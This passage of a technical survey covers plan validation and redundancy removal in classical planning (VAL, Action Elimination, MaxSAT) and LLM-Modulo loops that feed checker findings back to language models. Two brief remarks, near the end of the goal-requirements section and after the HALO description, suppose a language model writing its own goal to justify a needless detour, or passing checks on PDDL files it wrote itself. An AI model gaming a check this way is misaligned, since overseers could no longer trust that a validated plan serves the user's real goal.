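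Some quantities, such as the charge of a battery, change continuously between these events, so an invariant can fail at a moment when no action starts or ends. Howey and colleagues give the example *t*⁴ − 3*t* + 1 > 0 for *t* between 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at *t* = 1, so checking only the two ends would miss the failure. VAL therefore has to find where the function crosses zero, which in 2004 it could do for polynomials and certain exponential functions. Howey and colleagues needed this to plan operations for the Mars lander Beagle 2, where several activities together could drain the battery below its minimum.

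### Who checks the checker

VAL is a C++ program with many optimisations, and Abdulaziz and Lammich argue that these can obscure how the code relates to the definition of a valid plan. They found that VAL could accept invalid plans because it sometimes treated two different facts as the same. For example, the fact `(P O AOB)` satisfied the precondition `(P OA OB)`. Both become POAOB when the spaces are removed, which suggests that VAL was comparing the names without separators. In a delivery domain with depots called A, AB and BA, VAL could then accept a road from A to BA as a road from AB to A. VAL also sometimes rejected valid plans that contained an action with no preconditions.

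Neither error had shown up on the competition plans, but VAL crashed on 111 of them. INVAL, a validator by Patrik Haslum, accepted 1,374 plans from the same set, so VAL crashed on about one valid plan in twelve. A crash is easier to notice than a wrong verdict, but a script that counts everything except "valid" as a failure would record those plans as bad. Abdulaziz and Lammich reported the bugs to the developers.

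They also built a validator and proved it correct. They first defined a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs. The definition took 50 lines, compared with 224 lines of C++ for the corresponding part of VAL. They then wrote an efficient checking procedure and proved that it accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid under the definition. Isabelle generated executable code from this procedure. The proof covers every possible input, including combinations of names that tests could miss.

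The verified validator was about as fast as VAL in most domains. Its slowest check took 4.992 seconds, in a domain where VAL crashed on 13 of 50 plans. INVAL's slowest check took 51 seconds.

Users still have to trust the definition and the parser. The definition could be wrong, so Abdulaziz and Lammich proved further theorems as sanity checks, for instance that executing a well-typed plan never produces an ill-formed state. The proof doesn't cover the parser, and if the parser misreads a file, the validator will check the wrong plan. The 2018 version doesn't support actions with durations, but the project's page, *PDDL Plan Validator*, lists a verified validator for temporal planning that Abdulaziz and Koller published in 2022.

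Correct validators can give different verdicts where the rules of PDDL are unclear or where they enforce those rules with different strictness. VAL and INVAL both accept an object list that names a type but contains no objects, whereas the verified validator rejects it. This difference changed the verdict on one competition problem.

INVAL follows the formal definitions closely, which makes it slower. Asai's *ArriVAL* (2021) is also designed primarily for clarity and has only 941 lines of code. Tarski, a Python library for planning problems, can test whether an action is applicable and compute the next state, so researchers can build their own simulators on it.

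Some 2026 studies use their own executors. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi check that every line parses as an action, that its preconditions hold and that the final state satisfies the goal. *GAVEL* (2026) simulates plans on a graph of objects and their relations, and its validator reports safety violations as well as inapplicable actions and unmet goals. Custom executors can fit a task better than VAL, but they usually have far fewer users to find their bugs.

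Replaying known plans is one way to test a simulator or the action rules behind it. In another part of their study, Debnath and colleagues rebuilt the list of possible actions in each of seven domains and replayed 1,006 optimal plans using those lists. None failed. This is good evidence that the rebuilt actions are not too strict, but only plans that should fail could show whether they are too lenient.

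## Tracing what each step is for and finding removable steps

VAL accepts the six-step delivery plan, including the detour. To find the detour, a checker has to determine what each step contributes. It can start from a record of which facts each step supplies and what uses them.

### Causal links

A causal link connects a step that adds a fact with the later step, or the goal, that needs it. In Fink and Yang's definition for a plan with a fixed order, no step between the two may delete the fact or add it again. Each precondition therefore has exactly one link, which comes from the last earlier step that added the fact, or from the initial state if no step did.

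A program can extract all the links of a valid plan in one pass:

```
for each fact f in the initial state:
    supplier[f] ← start
for i = 1 to n:
    for each f in pre(step i): record the link supplier[f] → step i
    for each f in del(step i): clear supplier[f]
    for each f in add(step i): supplier[f] ← step i
for each f in G: record the link supplier[f] → goal
```

This is the validator's loop with some extra bookkeeping, and it takes about as long. The lookup always finds a supplier because the plan is valid. For the delivery plan it records 14 links, one for each precondition and goal fact. Four of them only carry road facts from the initial state to the drives. These are the other ten:

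| Supplier | Fact | Needed by |
|---|---|---|
| Start | truck at A | step 1 |
| Start | parcel at A | step 3 |
| 1. Drive A to C | truck at C | step 2 |
| 2. Drive C to A | truck at A | steps 3 and 4 |
| 3. Load at A | parcel in truck | step 5 |
| 4. Drive A to B | truck at B | steps 5 and 6 |
| 5. Unload at B | parcel at B | goal |
| 6. Drive B to A | truck at A | goal |

The table gives the purpose of each step but not every reason for the order. For example, it has no link from the loading step to the drive to B, because the truck can drive empty. Loading still has to come first, because the drive deletes `(truck-at A)`, which loading requires.

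Causal links come from partial-order planning, in which a planner leaves the order of two steps open until it has a reason to fix it. Noor and Siddiqui (2026), in *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution*, explain that such a planner needs causal links because, while the order is open, another step might come between the step that supplies a fact and the step that needs it, and delete the fact. This is called a threat, and the planner resolves it by ordering the deleting step before the supplying step or after the step that needs the fact. A partial-order plan is valid exactly when every precondition has a link that nothing threatens. In 1992, Kambhampati and Hendler based a theory of reusing and modifying plans on this idea. Their "validation structure" is the complete set of links, which serves as a proof that the plan is correct.

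Choosing the last supplier is only a convention. The extraction algorithm that Noor and Siddiqui use picks the earliest supplier whose fact survives until a later step needs it, because this tends to leave more freedom in ordering the steps. The choice can affect which steps look useful. In an example from Fink and Yang, someone who wants a cup of hot water pours hot water from a kettle into a cup and then microwaves it. The last-supplier rule links the microwave step to the goal, because that step is the last to make the water hot. The earliest-supplier rule traces the heat to the initial state, so the microwave step supplies nothing. The delivery detour gets the same links under both rules, because step 1 destroys the initial `(truck-at A)` and only step 2 restores it before loading.

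### Backward, greedy and perfect justification

Tracing the links back from the goal is the simplest form of causal-support analysis. The goal relies on steps 5 and 6. Step 5 relies on steps 3 and 4, and step 6 relies on step 4. Steps 3 and 4 both rely on step 2, which relies on step 1. Every step in the delivery plan, including both halves of the detour, therefore has a path to the goal.

Fink and Yang call a step with such a path *backward justified*. Any step without one is redundant, and all such steps can be removed together. The remaining steps still have the steps that supply their facts, and removing steps cannot introduce a new deletion of a fact they need. With the short goal, which omits the truck's return, step 6 loses its only link, so the trace flags it as redundant even though the user asked for it. An unexpected result like this can mean that the goal was mistranslated.

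But a step can have a path to the goal and still be unnecessary. The links record how each fact became true in this plan, but the fact might have been true anyway. Step 2 brings the truck back to A for loading, but the truck would also have been there if it had never left.

The next test is to delete each step in turn and validate what remains. If every deletion breaks the plan, Fink and Yang call the plan *well-justified*. The microwave step fails this test. The delivery plan passes, even though steps 1 and 2, which make up the detour, can be removed together, because deleting either one alone breaks the plan and the other four steps are all essential.

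The test for *greedy justification* is stricter. It removes a step, then every later step that becomes impossible as a result. If the remaining plan still reaches the goal, the step is not greedily justified. Fink and Yang's example is a plan to fill a cup with water, empty it, fill it again and put it in a microwave. Removing any one step alone breaks the plan. But without the emptying step, the second filling is impossible because the cup is already full, so the test removes that step too. The remaining plan still puts a full cup in the microwave, so the emptying step is not greedily justified. Steps 1 and 2 of the delivery plan fail the test together in the same way.

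A plan is *perfectly justified* if no set of steps can be removed without making the plan invalid. This is the standard that matches the definition of redundancy, and it applies to whole plans rather than individual steps.

Each condition is stricter than the one above it in this table:

| Condition | What it rules out | A wasteful plan that still meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Backward justified | Steps with no path of links to the goal | Pouring hot water, then heating it |
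| Well-justified | Any step that can go alone | The delivery plan with its detour |
| Greedily justified | Any step that can go together with the steps it makes impossible | The lid-and-power plan, described below |
| Perfectly justified | Any removable set of steps | None, although a shorter plan may exist |

### Action Elimination

Fink and Yang had already turned the greedy test into an algorithm for removing redundant steps from plans. Nakhost and Müller (2010), in *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search*, rediscovered it and called it Action Elimination, the name planning researchers now use. The listing follows the version in Med and Chrpa (2022), *On Speeding Up Methods for Identifying Redundant Actions in Plans*.

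```
removed ← empty set
s ← initial state
for i = 1 to n, passing over steps in removed:
    marked ← {i}
    t ← s
    for j = i + 1 to n, passing over steps in removed:
        if step j is applicable in t:
            t ← result of step j in t
        else:
            add j to marked
    if the goal holds in t:
        add all of marked to removed
    else:
        s ← result of step i in s
```

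The outer loop tries removing each step *i* in turn. The inner loop simulates the rest of the plan and skips any step that can no longer be executed. If the goal holds at the end, the algorithm permanently deletes step *i* and the skipped steps. Otherwise it restores them, executes step *i* and moves on. An implementation should keep the original step numbers, as Med and Chrpa do, because the 2010 pseudocode, taken literally, renumbers the plan after a deletion and then moves past one step without testing or executing it.

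On the delivery plan, the algorithm makes five attempts:

| Step left out | Later steps that become impossible | State at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive A to C | 2 | truck at A, parcel at B | Delete 1 and 2 |
| 3. Load at A | 5 | truck at A, parcel at A | Keep |
| 4. Drive A to B | 5 and 6 | truck at A, parcel in truck | Keep |
| 5. Unload at B | none | truck at A, parcel in truck | Keep |
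| 6. Drive B to A | none | truck at B, parcel at B | Keep |

The four-step plan remains. The first attempt works because leaving out step 1 makes step 2 impossible, so the algorithm removes both. Starting from step 2 would have failed because, with step 1 already executed, the truck would be stuck at C and every later step would be impossible.

If no action has more than *p* preconditions, the running time for an *n*-step plan is at most proportional to *n*²*p*. A 200-step plan needs at most 19,900 applicability checks in the inner loop, which a computer can do easily.

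Several variants trade speed against thoroughness. One of the narrowest looks only for pairs of inverse actions, where the second undoes the first and nothing in between depends on the first or conflicts with the removal. The trip to C and back is such a pair. Med and Chrpa generalise this to *action cycles*, sets of steps, not necessarily adjacent, whose removal leaves the state after the last of them unchanged. When Action Elimination detects a cycle, it can stop simulating, because the rest of the plan will run as before. In the delivery plan, it could stop right after skipping step 2.

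Another variant takes action costs into account. *On Different Strategies for Eliminating Redundant Actions from Plans* (Balyo, Chrpa and Kilani, 2014) shows why this matters with the example of a truck on a ring road with ten depots. The truck is at depot 1 and has to reach depot 10, which is next door. The plan drives from 1 to 10, back to 1, and then all the way round through 2, 3 and the other depots to 10, which makes 11 drives. Action Elimination first tries removing the first drive. This makes the drive back impossible, but the long way round still works, so the algorithm deletes those two drives and leaves nine. The plan is now perfectly justified because no more drives can be removed, but it is still nine times as long as necessary.

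Their *Greedy Action Elimination* tests every starting step before deleting anything, then removes the set with the highest total cost. In the ring example, the truck is already at its destination before it drives back to depot 1, and leaving out that drive makes all the later ones impossible. The algorithm removes this set of ten drives, leaving only the first drive. The drawback is a worst-case running time proportional to *n*³*p*.

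None of these variants can add a step, so they can't replace a loaded drive through C with a direct one. Nakhost and Müller pair Action Elimination with a second method that can make such replacements. It explores a limited number of states around each state the plan visits, then searches for the lowest-cost path through the explored states. They calculated that this post-processing would have moved any one of the planners ranked third to fifth in a 2008 competition up to second place.

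### The lid and the power

Nakhost and Müller acknowledge that Action Elimination can't find every removable step. A machine with a lid and a power switch shows how it fails. At the start the lid is closed and the power is on, and the goal is the same: lid closed, power on. The plan has three steps:

1. Open the lid.
2. Cut the power.
3. Close up, which requires the lid to be open and the power to be off, and which closes the lid and restores the power.

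The goal holds before the plan begins, so all three steps are redundant. But Action Elimination keeps them all because each attempt to remove a step leaves the goal unmet. Without step 1, the power still goes off in step 2, and step 3 is impossible because the lid is closed, so the machine ends up without power. Without step 2, step 3 is impossible because the power is on, so the lid stays open. Without step 3, the lid stays open and the power stays off.

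The algorithm drops a step only when that step becomes *impossible*. After step 1 is removed, cutting the power is still possible but now harmful, because the step that would have restored the power has also been removed. To succeed, the algorithm would have to remove steps 1 and 2 at the same time, and neither depends on the other.

Comparing states would catch this case, since the state after step 3 is identical to the initial state, and it also finds the delivery detour. But it fails when a useful step happens inside the loop. For example, if someone replaces a label on the machine between steps 2 and 3, and the goal requires the new label, no state recurs even though the same three steps are still redundant.

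Deleting loops first can also rule out a shorter plan. In an example adapted from Salerno and colleagues, three lamps are off, and the goal is to have them all on. Step 1 turns on lamps 1 and 2 together, and step 2 turns both off again. Steps 3, 4 and 5 turn on lamps 1, 3 and 2 separately. Steps 1 and 2 form a loop, and deleting them leaves a perfectly justified plan of three steps, although steps 1 and 4 alone would have reached the goal.

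### Finding the best set to remove

The ring and lamp examples show that a plan can have several perfectly justified reductions with different costs. The one with the lowest cost is the *minimal reduction*, found by removing the redundant set of steps with the highest total cost. A plan with *n* steps has 2ⁿ subsets. The delivery plan has 64, which a program can test one by one, but a plan of 100 steps has more than 10³⁰, which is too many to test that way.

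Skipping most of the subsets is hard in general. Suppose each of many round trips supplies a few villages, no trip depends on another, and the goal is to supply every village. The plan that makes all the trips is valid, and its shortest reduction uses the fewest trips that still reach every village. Finding that reduction is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, and no such method is known.

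When trips are independent, it is easy to reach *some* perfectly justified plan by cancelling trips one at a time until no more can go. It is no longer easy when steps depend on each other, as with the lid and the power. Fink and Yang proved that finding a perfectly justified version of a plan is NP-hard. According to Med and Chrpa, the proof encodes 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about satisfying many logical conditions at once, as the question of whether anything can be removed from a plan. Deciding whether a plan can be reduced to below a given cost is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and that a proposed answer is easy to check.

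If a tool reports that certain steps are redundant, a reviewer can check this by deleting them and running VAL on the rest. There is generally no such quick test for a report that no steps are redundant.

Balyo and colleagues solve the problem exactly by turning it into logic. Each step gets a variable that is true if the step stays in the plan. For the delivery plan, call these *k*₁ to *k*₆. The formula must ensure that each step that stays has its preconditions, so for each precondition it lists the possible suppliers and requires that nothing in between destroys the fact. Leaving out the road facts and the auxiliary variables that record the choice of supplier, the conditions are these:

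- Step 2 needs the truck at C, so *k*₂ implies *k*₁.
- Steps 3 and 4 need the truck at A, so *k*₃ and *k*₄ each imply "not *k*₁, or *k*₂".
- Step 5 needs the parcel in the truck and the truck at B, so *k*₅ implies *k*₃ and *k*₄.
- Step 6 needs the truck at B, so *k*₆ implies *k*₄.
- The goal needs the parcel at B, so *k*₅ must be true.
- The goal also needs the truck at A, so either *k*₆ is true, or *k*₄ is false and "not *k*₁, or *k*₂" holds.

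The parcel forces *k*₅, which forces *k*₃ and *k*₄. Since the truck does go to B, *k*₆ must also be true. The remaining constraints make *k*₁ and *k*₂ imply each other, so the formula has exactly two solutions, one with both halves of the detour and one with neither. Unlike the link table, the formula accounts for the initial state as an alternative supplier of the truck's presence at A.

Balyo and colleagues use a MaxSAT solver to find the lowest-cost solution. The solver must satisfy every hard condition, and it maximizes the total weight of the soft conditions it satisfies. The conditions above are hard. Each step also has a soft condition that the step is absent, weighted by the step's cost. A second run removes any leftover zero-cost steps.

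The number of conditions in the formula can grow with the cube of the plan's length, because any step might supply or destroy any fact.

Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, in *Eliminating Redundant Actions from Plans using Classical Planning*, turn the problem back into planning. Their new task goes through the old plan from start to finish and decides at each position whether to keep the step or skip it. In PDDL, the two choices for the loading step could look like this:

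```
(:action keep-3
  :precondition (and (pos-2) (truck-at A) (parcel-at A))
  :effect (and (not (pos-2)) (pos-3)
               (not (parcel-at A)) (parcel-in-truck)))
(:action skip-3
  :precondition (pos-2)
  :effect (and (not (pos-2)) (pos-3)))
```

The facts `pos-0` to `pos-6` track progress through the original plan, which keeps the steps in order. Keeping a step has its original cost, and skipping one has zero cost, so a planner that guarantees a minimum-cost plan finds a minimal reduction. Here it skips steps 1 and 2 and keeps the other four. If some of the original actions have zero cost, the method gives each a small cost and scales up the others, so that the planner also drops useless zero-cost steps.

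Planning is a reasonable choice here because these tasks are unusually simple, although planning in general is even harder than NP-complete problems are thought to be. There are at most two options at each position, and the process never goes back.

The search can also skip many steps that clearly must stay. Med and Chrpa call a step a *plan action landmark* if every reduction of the plan contains it. Identifying all landmarks is itself intractable, but some are obvious. In the delivery plan, only step 5 can put the parcel at B, so it must stay. Step 5 needs the parcel in the truck, which only step 3 provides, and the truck at B, which only step 4 provides. Salerno and colleagues extend the idea to facts that a landmark makes false. Step 4 takes the truck away from A, and only step 6 can bring it back, so step 6 must stay too. The search only has to consider steps 1 and 2, which leaves 4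 combinations instead of 64.

### How much the methods find in planners' plans

Balyo and colleagues tested these methods on plans from three conventional planners, set to find any plan as fast as possible in domains from a 2011 competition. The table shows five of the 26 planner-domain combinations. "Removable" is the exact maximum found by the MaxSAT method.

| Planner and domain | Total cost of plans | Removable | Removed by Action Elimination | Removed by Greedy Action Elimination |
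|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric FF, elevators | 25,618 | 2,842 | 2,842 | 2,842 |
| Fast Downward, barman | 7,763 | 926 | 753 | 780 |
| Fast Downward, sokoban | 1,239 | 102 | 58 | 58 |
| Madagascar, elevators | 117,641 | 28,933 | 24,096 | 24,728 |
| Madagascar, transport | 20,496 | 7,736 | 6,928 | 7,507 |

Action Elimination reached the maximum in 18 of the 26 combinations, and the greedy version did so in 21. So plans on which the simple algorithm falls short of the maximum do occur in practice, though not often. Searching only for inverse pairs removed much less. In Madagascar's elevator plans, it reduced the total plan cost by 7,014 out of a possible 28,933.

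The exact method was fast in these tests, although theory suggests it could be slow. It took about 250 seconds for all 17 sokoban plans together and under 40 seconds for every other set. There is little reason not to use it in a checker that looks at one plan at a time, with Action Elimination as a fallback for the rare plan that takes too long.

Salerno and colleagues tested the planning formulation on a larger set of 700 plans, which five planners had produced for competition tasks from 2014 and 2018. In their first evaluation, it lowered the cost of 283 plans. In their later journal article, they report that the average share of redundant steps was about 4% for the planners LAMA and BFWS, 12% for Madagascar and 22.75% for YAHSP3. The share varied widely between domains. In Transport, a competition domain similar to the delivery example, 26% of the steps in YAHSP3's 20 plans were redundant,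 while Cerberus's six plans had no redundant steps.

All five planners were optimized for finding a plan quickly, which encourages unnecessary steps, so these percentages are weak evidence about language models' plans, which need to be measured separately.

With 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each plan, the planning formulation solved 688 of the 700 cases and the MaxSAT method solved 687. Including setup time, the planning formulation was faster on 608 cases and MaxSAT on 77. Salerno and colleagues then built a test that suits their own method. They took plans in which an agent visits every cell of a grid and made each move use up the fuel, so the agent had to refuel between moves. Any earlier refuelling could then have supplied the fuel for any later move, but every move in between used it up. The MaxSAT method ran out of memory on all these plans while building its formula, and the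 planning formulation solved them all.

Using landmarks, the method identified on average 86.5% of a plan's steps as necessary before any search. In five of the 17 domains, it identified every step of every plan as necessary, which proves those plans perfectly justified without a search. A checker can often certify a plan this way in time at most quadratic in its length, even though the general problem is intractable.

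### Steps with a purpose outside the model

The methods so far judge each step only against the formal goal. Suppose that step 3 of the lid-and-power plan is a technician inspecting the inside of the machine and then closing it up. The inspection is the reason for the visit, but if the domain model has no fact for "inspected", the visit does not change the final state, and an exact method will correctly report that all three steps are redundant.

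The same happens with courtesies. A plan might have the driver phone the recipient before unloading. If nothing in the model requires the recipient to know about the delivery, the call has no path to the goal, and even the simplest trace will correctly flag it as unnecessary in the model, though it probably is justified in the actual task.

These verdicts can depend strongly on the goal, as an experiment by Salerno and colleagues shows. They looked for steps whose effects could not help to reach the goal, even indirectly, whichever other steps one removed. In the same set of plans, these made up 0.7% of all steps with the full goals, 23.5% with only half of each task's goal facts, and 41.1% with a quarter. They were studying how to reuse old plans for smaller tasks, but a goal that omits something the user wants will make useful steps look pointless in the same way.

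The standard reply is that the model should include such requirements. In the machine example, step 3 would add a fact `inspected`, which would also become part of the goal. Step 3 would then have a link to the goal that no other step could replace, and steps 1 and 2 are necessary for step 3, so the plan would be perfectly justified.

If `recipient-informed` were only added to the goal, the driver could still make the phone call after leaving. If the call has to come first, it is better to make `recipient-informed` a precondition of unloading. The validator will then reject a plan without the call because unloading is unsupported, whereas before the change it would at best have accepted a plan that included the call.

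Users cannot realistically list every such requirement in advance, but they may recognise one when they see a flagged step. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans from three domains and collected 168 questions. In 75 of these, the most common kind, people asked why an action was in the plan rather than left out. The researchers' system turns a user's question into a constraint on the planning model, for instance that the plan must not include a certain action. A planner solves the restricted problem, and the user can discover what they want by comparing the two plans and adding further constraints.

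A checker of model-written plans could treat redundancy the same way, by showing the user the plan with and without the flagged steps instead of silently deleting them. The user can then drop the steps or name the requirement they serve. Some of these requirements can't be expressed as causal links. In *Rationale in Planning*, Polyak and Tate group the reasons behind plans into causality, dependencies and decisions, and causal links mainly cover the first.

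Any step can be made necessary by adding one of its effects to the goal. If driving to a depot added a `visited` fact and the goal included `(visited C)`, the delivery plan's detour to C would be justified. That is right if the user wants the truck to stop at C. But if the language model that wrote the plan also writes the goal, it can justify its own detour, so any requirement used to justify a flagged step should come from the user.

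## Returning the checker's findings to the language model

A checker can report a step whose preconditions are false or a set of steps that the plan doesn't need. These findings can go to a person, or back to the language model with a request for a better plan. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) gives a general description of returning findings to the model and names the arrangement LLM-Modulo.

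### The parts of LLM-Modulo

The language model's main job is to read the task and propose a candidate plan. The design makes no assumptions about the plan's quality. The model can also convert the plan into the format each checker needs.

Kambhampati and colleagues call the checkers critics. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether each step can happen or whether a trip stays within its budget. For a PDDL task, the hard critic can be VAL, a simulator or a short program that tests one rule. Soft critics evaluate style and preferences, such as whether a person would find the plan easy to follow. A soft critic can itself be a language model, because nobody relies on it for a guarantee. A critic may report only that the plan is wrong, or it may identify one fault, list them all or suggest a replacement for part of the plan.

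A controller merges the criticisms into the next prompt. The simplest controller takes them in turn. Others use a language model to summarize them, or vary the prompt to push the planner towards a different kind of plan. The loop stops when every hard critic accepts the plan or when it reaches the round limit, which was 10 or 15 in the early experiments.

People contribute before the loop starts. For each domain, an expert develops the domain model with a language model's help and approves the result. For each problem, the user fills in whatever the request left out. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the loop's rounds because reading every failed plan would take too much time. Someone who keeps prompting until the answer looks right may also be supplying the answer, like the questioners whose reactions told the horse Clever Hans when to stop tapping.

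Anyone with a domain model, an initial state and a goal could run a planner instead of the loop. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a planner can use orders of magnitude less compute on problems it can handle, and the delivery example is one of those. They justify the loop for tasks that no single formal model covers. They compare it to NASA mission planning, where several reviewers each certify only that they have no objection from their own point of view.

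### A worked example

Suppose the model proposes the missing-load plan, which VAL rejects at step 4. The controller has to turn VAL's report into a prompt. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* does it with a fixed sentence that gives the number of the failed step and then lists the unmet preconditions. A language model first puts those into English, with the help of a one-line description of each predicate. The message would read roughly like this:

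> Step 4, unloading at B, is not possible because the parcel is not in the truck.

The next prompt contains the task, the failed plan and this message. A naive repair would insert a loading step directly before the unloading, and VAL would reject that step because the parcel is still at A. This second message may lead the model to load the parcel before leaving A. If it puts the loading step after the return from C, the result is the original six-step plan.

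VAL accepts this plan, so the loop stops with the trip to C still in the plan. The feedback never included the detour because a validity critic does not check for detours.

Once VAL had accepted the plan, a redundancy critic would run Action Elimination or an exact method and report that the plan stays valid without steps 1 and 2. The model could then drop them, or the system could ask the user whether the truck has a reason to visit C. It isn't obvious whether this critic should be hard or soft. Its test is exact, but whether a harmless detour matters is a matter of preference, and a hard critic could keep rejecting usable plans until the rounds run out. A sensible system would at least keep the last valid plan.

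### What the loop guarantees

Every plan that leaves the loop has passed all the hard critics, so it is as sound as they are. With VAL as the critic, any errors in the domain model or the goal carry over to the plan.

Returning the checker's findings produces a plan only if the language model eventually proposes a good one. In earlier experiments that Kambhampati and colleagues summarise, up to 15 rounds of criticism from VAL raised success to 82% in Blocksworld, where a robot hand stacks blocks, and to 70% in Logistics, where trucks and planes move packages. In Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and facts, success reached only about 10%. VAL checked plans just as exactly there, but the model rarely proposed one that VAL could accept.

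### Travel and scheduling

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tests the loop on tasks written in ordinary language. In Travel Planner, the model must produce a full itinerary, with flights, meals and rooms, within a budget. In Trip Planning, it must order three to ten cities around fixed dates and available flights. In Meeting Planning, it must fit as many meetings with friends as possible into a day, and in Calendar Scheduling, it must find a time when everyone is free. The loop had at most 10 rounds. The table compares its success rate with that of a single direct answer.

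| Task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planner | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Trip Planning | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Meeting Planning | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Calendar Scheduling | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

The gains are large, but the loop had more attempts than the direct answer. Its critics also came from the benchmarks' own evaluation code, so the system could check its plans against the grading criteria before submitting one. Someone with a new task would have to write the critics first. This may not take much work, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote critics that, after small fixes, worked as well as the existing ones.

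The loop helps little when the model's guesses are poor, as in Trip Planning. On the 200 problems with ten cities, the loop raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 8 correct answers to 15 and GPT-4o from none to 6, while GPT-4o mini stayed at zero.

More varied guesses improved results. GPT-4o mini's success rate in Calendar Scheduling rose from 61.6% to 87.4% when it proposed several schedules in each round instead of one. Deleting rejected accommodation from the next prompt raised GPT-4o's success rate in Travel Planner from 21.1% to 36.1%.

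The task in Meeting Planning is to meet as many friends as possible, but the critic tests only whether each planned meeting is feasible. It would accept a schedule with a single feasible meeting, much as VAL accepts plans with detours.

### Does the model use the criticism?

A loop can succeed because the model learns from the criticism or because it gets more attempts. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, separated these effects using GPT-4 on 100 problems per domain. In some runs, GPT-4 criticised its own plans for up to 15 rounds. In others, VAL criticised them in varying detail. In a third set, GPT-4 repeatedly received the same prompt, with no history or criticism, until VAL accepted an answer.

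| Method | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40% | 4% |
| Criticism from GPT-4 itself | 55% | 0% |
| VAL, only "wrong" | 60% | 10% |
| VAL, first error | 87% | 8% |
| VAL, all errors | 83% | 6% |
| Same prompt up to 15 times | 68% | 9% |
| Same prompt up to 25 times | 72% | 14% |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the amount of feedback makes very little difference and that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. This fits their results on Mystery Blocksworld and the two puzzles they also tested, a number game and graph colouring, but not on Blocksworld. There, the model solved 27 more problems out of 100 when told the first error than when told only that its plan was wrong, a difference far too large to be due to chance. It also solved 15 more than it did with 25 attempts without feedback.

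Listing every error brought no further gain. This may be because later errors often follow from the first, as when a failed unloading leaves the parcel missing from B, and the model could infer them.

If GPT-4 had a 40% chance of solving each Blocksworld problem on every blind attempt, and the attempts were independent, 15 attempts would solve 99.95% of the problems (1 − 0.6¹⁵). They solved 68%. So GPT-4 could solve some problems easily and others almost never, and more rounds would help little with the second group without better information.

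Gundawar and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4o mini in Calendar Scheduling. A bare rejection did consistently worse than full criticism, but the first criticism alone did about as well as all of them. A plan checker therefore only needs to send the first failed step and its unmet preconditions, which VAL already produces.

### Training on VAL's feedback

The checker's findings can also be used to train the model, so that it writes better plans in the first place. Verma and colleagues did this in 2025 with PDDL-Instruct. In the first phase, the model studies correct and deliberately faulty plans, each with an explanation of why its steps work or fail. In the second, it writes its own plans as a chain of states and actions, and VAL checks each step. The training first corrects the steps and then the whole plan, and repeats this up to 15 times.

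The test had 100 problems in each domain and allowed one attempt per problem, without feedback. "Pass or fail" and "detailed" refer to the VAL feedback the model received during training.

| Model and domain | Before training | Pass or fail | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Blocksworld | 28% | 89% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, Mystery Blocksworld | 1% | 49% | 64% |
| Llama-3-8B, Logistics | 11% | 72% | 79% |
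| GPT-4, Blocksworld | 35% | 84% | 91% |
| GPT-4, Mystery Blocksworld | 3% | 44% | 59% |
| GPT-4, Logistics | 6% | 69% | 78% |

More detailed feedback helped in all six comparisons. It helped most in Mystery Blocksworld, where including the detail in GPT-4's prompts had made no difference. Perhaps a model needs many corrections, rather than a few, before it can use rules with misleading names.

Unlike the loop, training doesn't guarantee that the plans a model returns are valid. After training, Llama-3-8B still wrote invalid plans for 6 of the 100 Blocksworld problems, and only a final check can identify them. Verma and colleagues suggest putting a trained model inside an LLM-Modulo loop, which should then need fewer rounds. Their method aims for any plan that reaches the goal "regardless of path length", so a model could learn to write detours such as the trip to C and back without ever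 being corrected.

### An orchestrator with repair routines

HALO, a June 2026 system described in *Training the Orchestrator*, places an orchestrator between the checker and the model. Language models first turn a request into PDDL files, Fast Downward searches for a plan and VAL checks the result. If something fails, the orchestrator chooses one of 21 agents to make the next repair. Most agents are prompts for a language model to fix one kind of error in the files. The orchestrator is Llama-3-8B, trained on 12,000 to 15,000 choices that GPT-5-mini had made in runs that ended with a valid plan. An earlier version of the framework used a large commercial model as the orchestrator.

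Five of the agents are ordinary programs that edit the plan directly:

- The variable swapper tries different orders for an action's arguments until VAL accepts the plan.
- The reorderer rotates the sequence or swaps steps that their preconditions and effects show to be out of order.
- The redundancy stripper removes steps that undo earlier ones, repeat the previous step or contribute nothing to the goal.
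- The truncator cuts the plan at the earliest state in which the goal holds.
- The subplan filler calls Fast Downward to bridge a gap between two valid parts.

HALO solved 94.9% of problems from PlanBench, compared with 91.6% when GPT-5-mini chose the agents and 97.8% when Gemini 3 Flash did. On trip, meeting and calendar problems from the benchmark that Gundawar and colleagues used, the figures were 88.8%, 51.5% and 91.7%. HALO's choices cost about $0.004 per task, while GPT-5-mini's cost $0.18 to $0.22 and Gemini 3 Flash's cost $0.06 to $0.08. The paper notes that current frontier models can solve most of these scheduling problems without any framework, so the low direct scores from 2024 are out of date.

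"Success" here means only that VAL accepts the final plan under the final PDDL files. The system wrote and revised those files itself, so a valid plan for a mistranslated goal also counts as a success.

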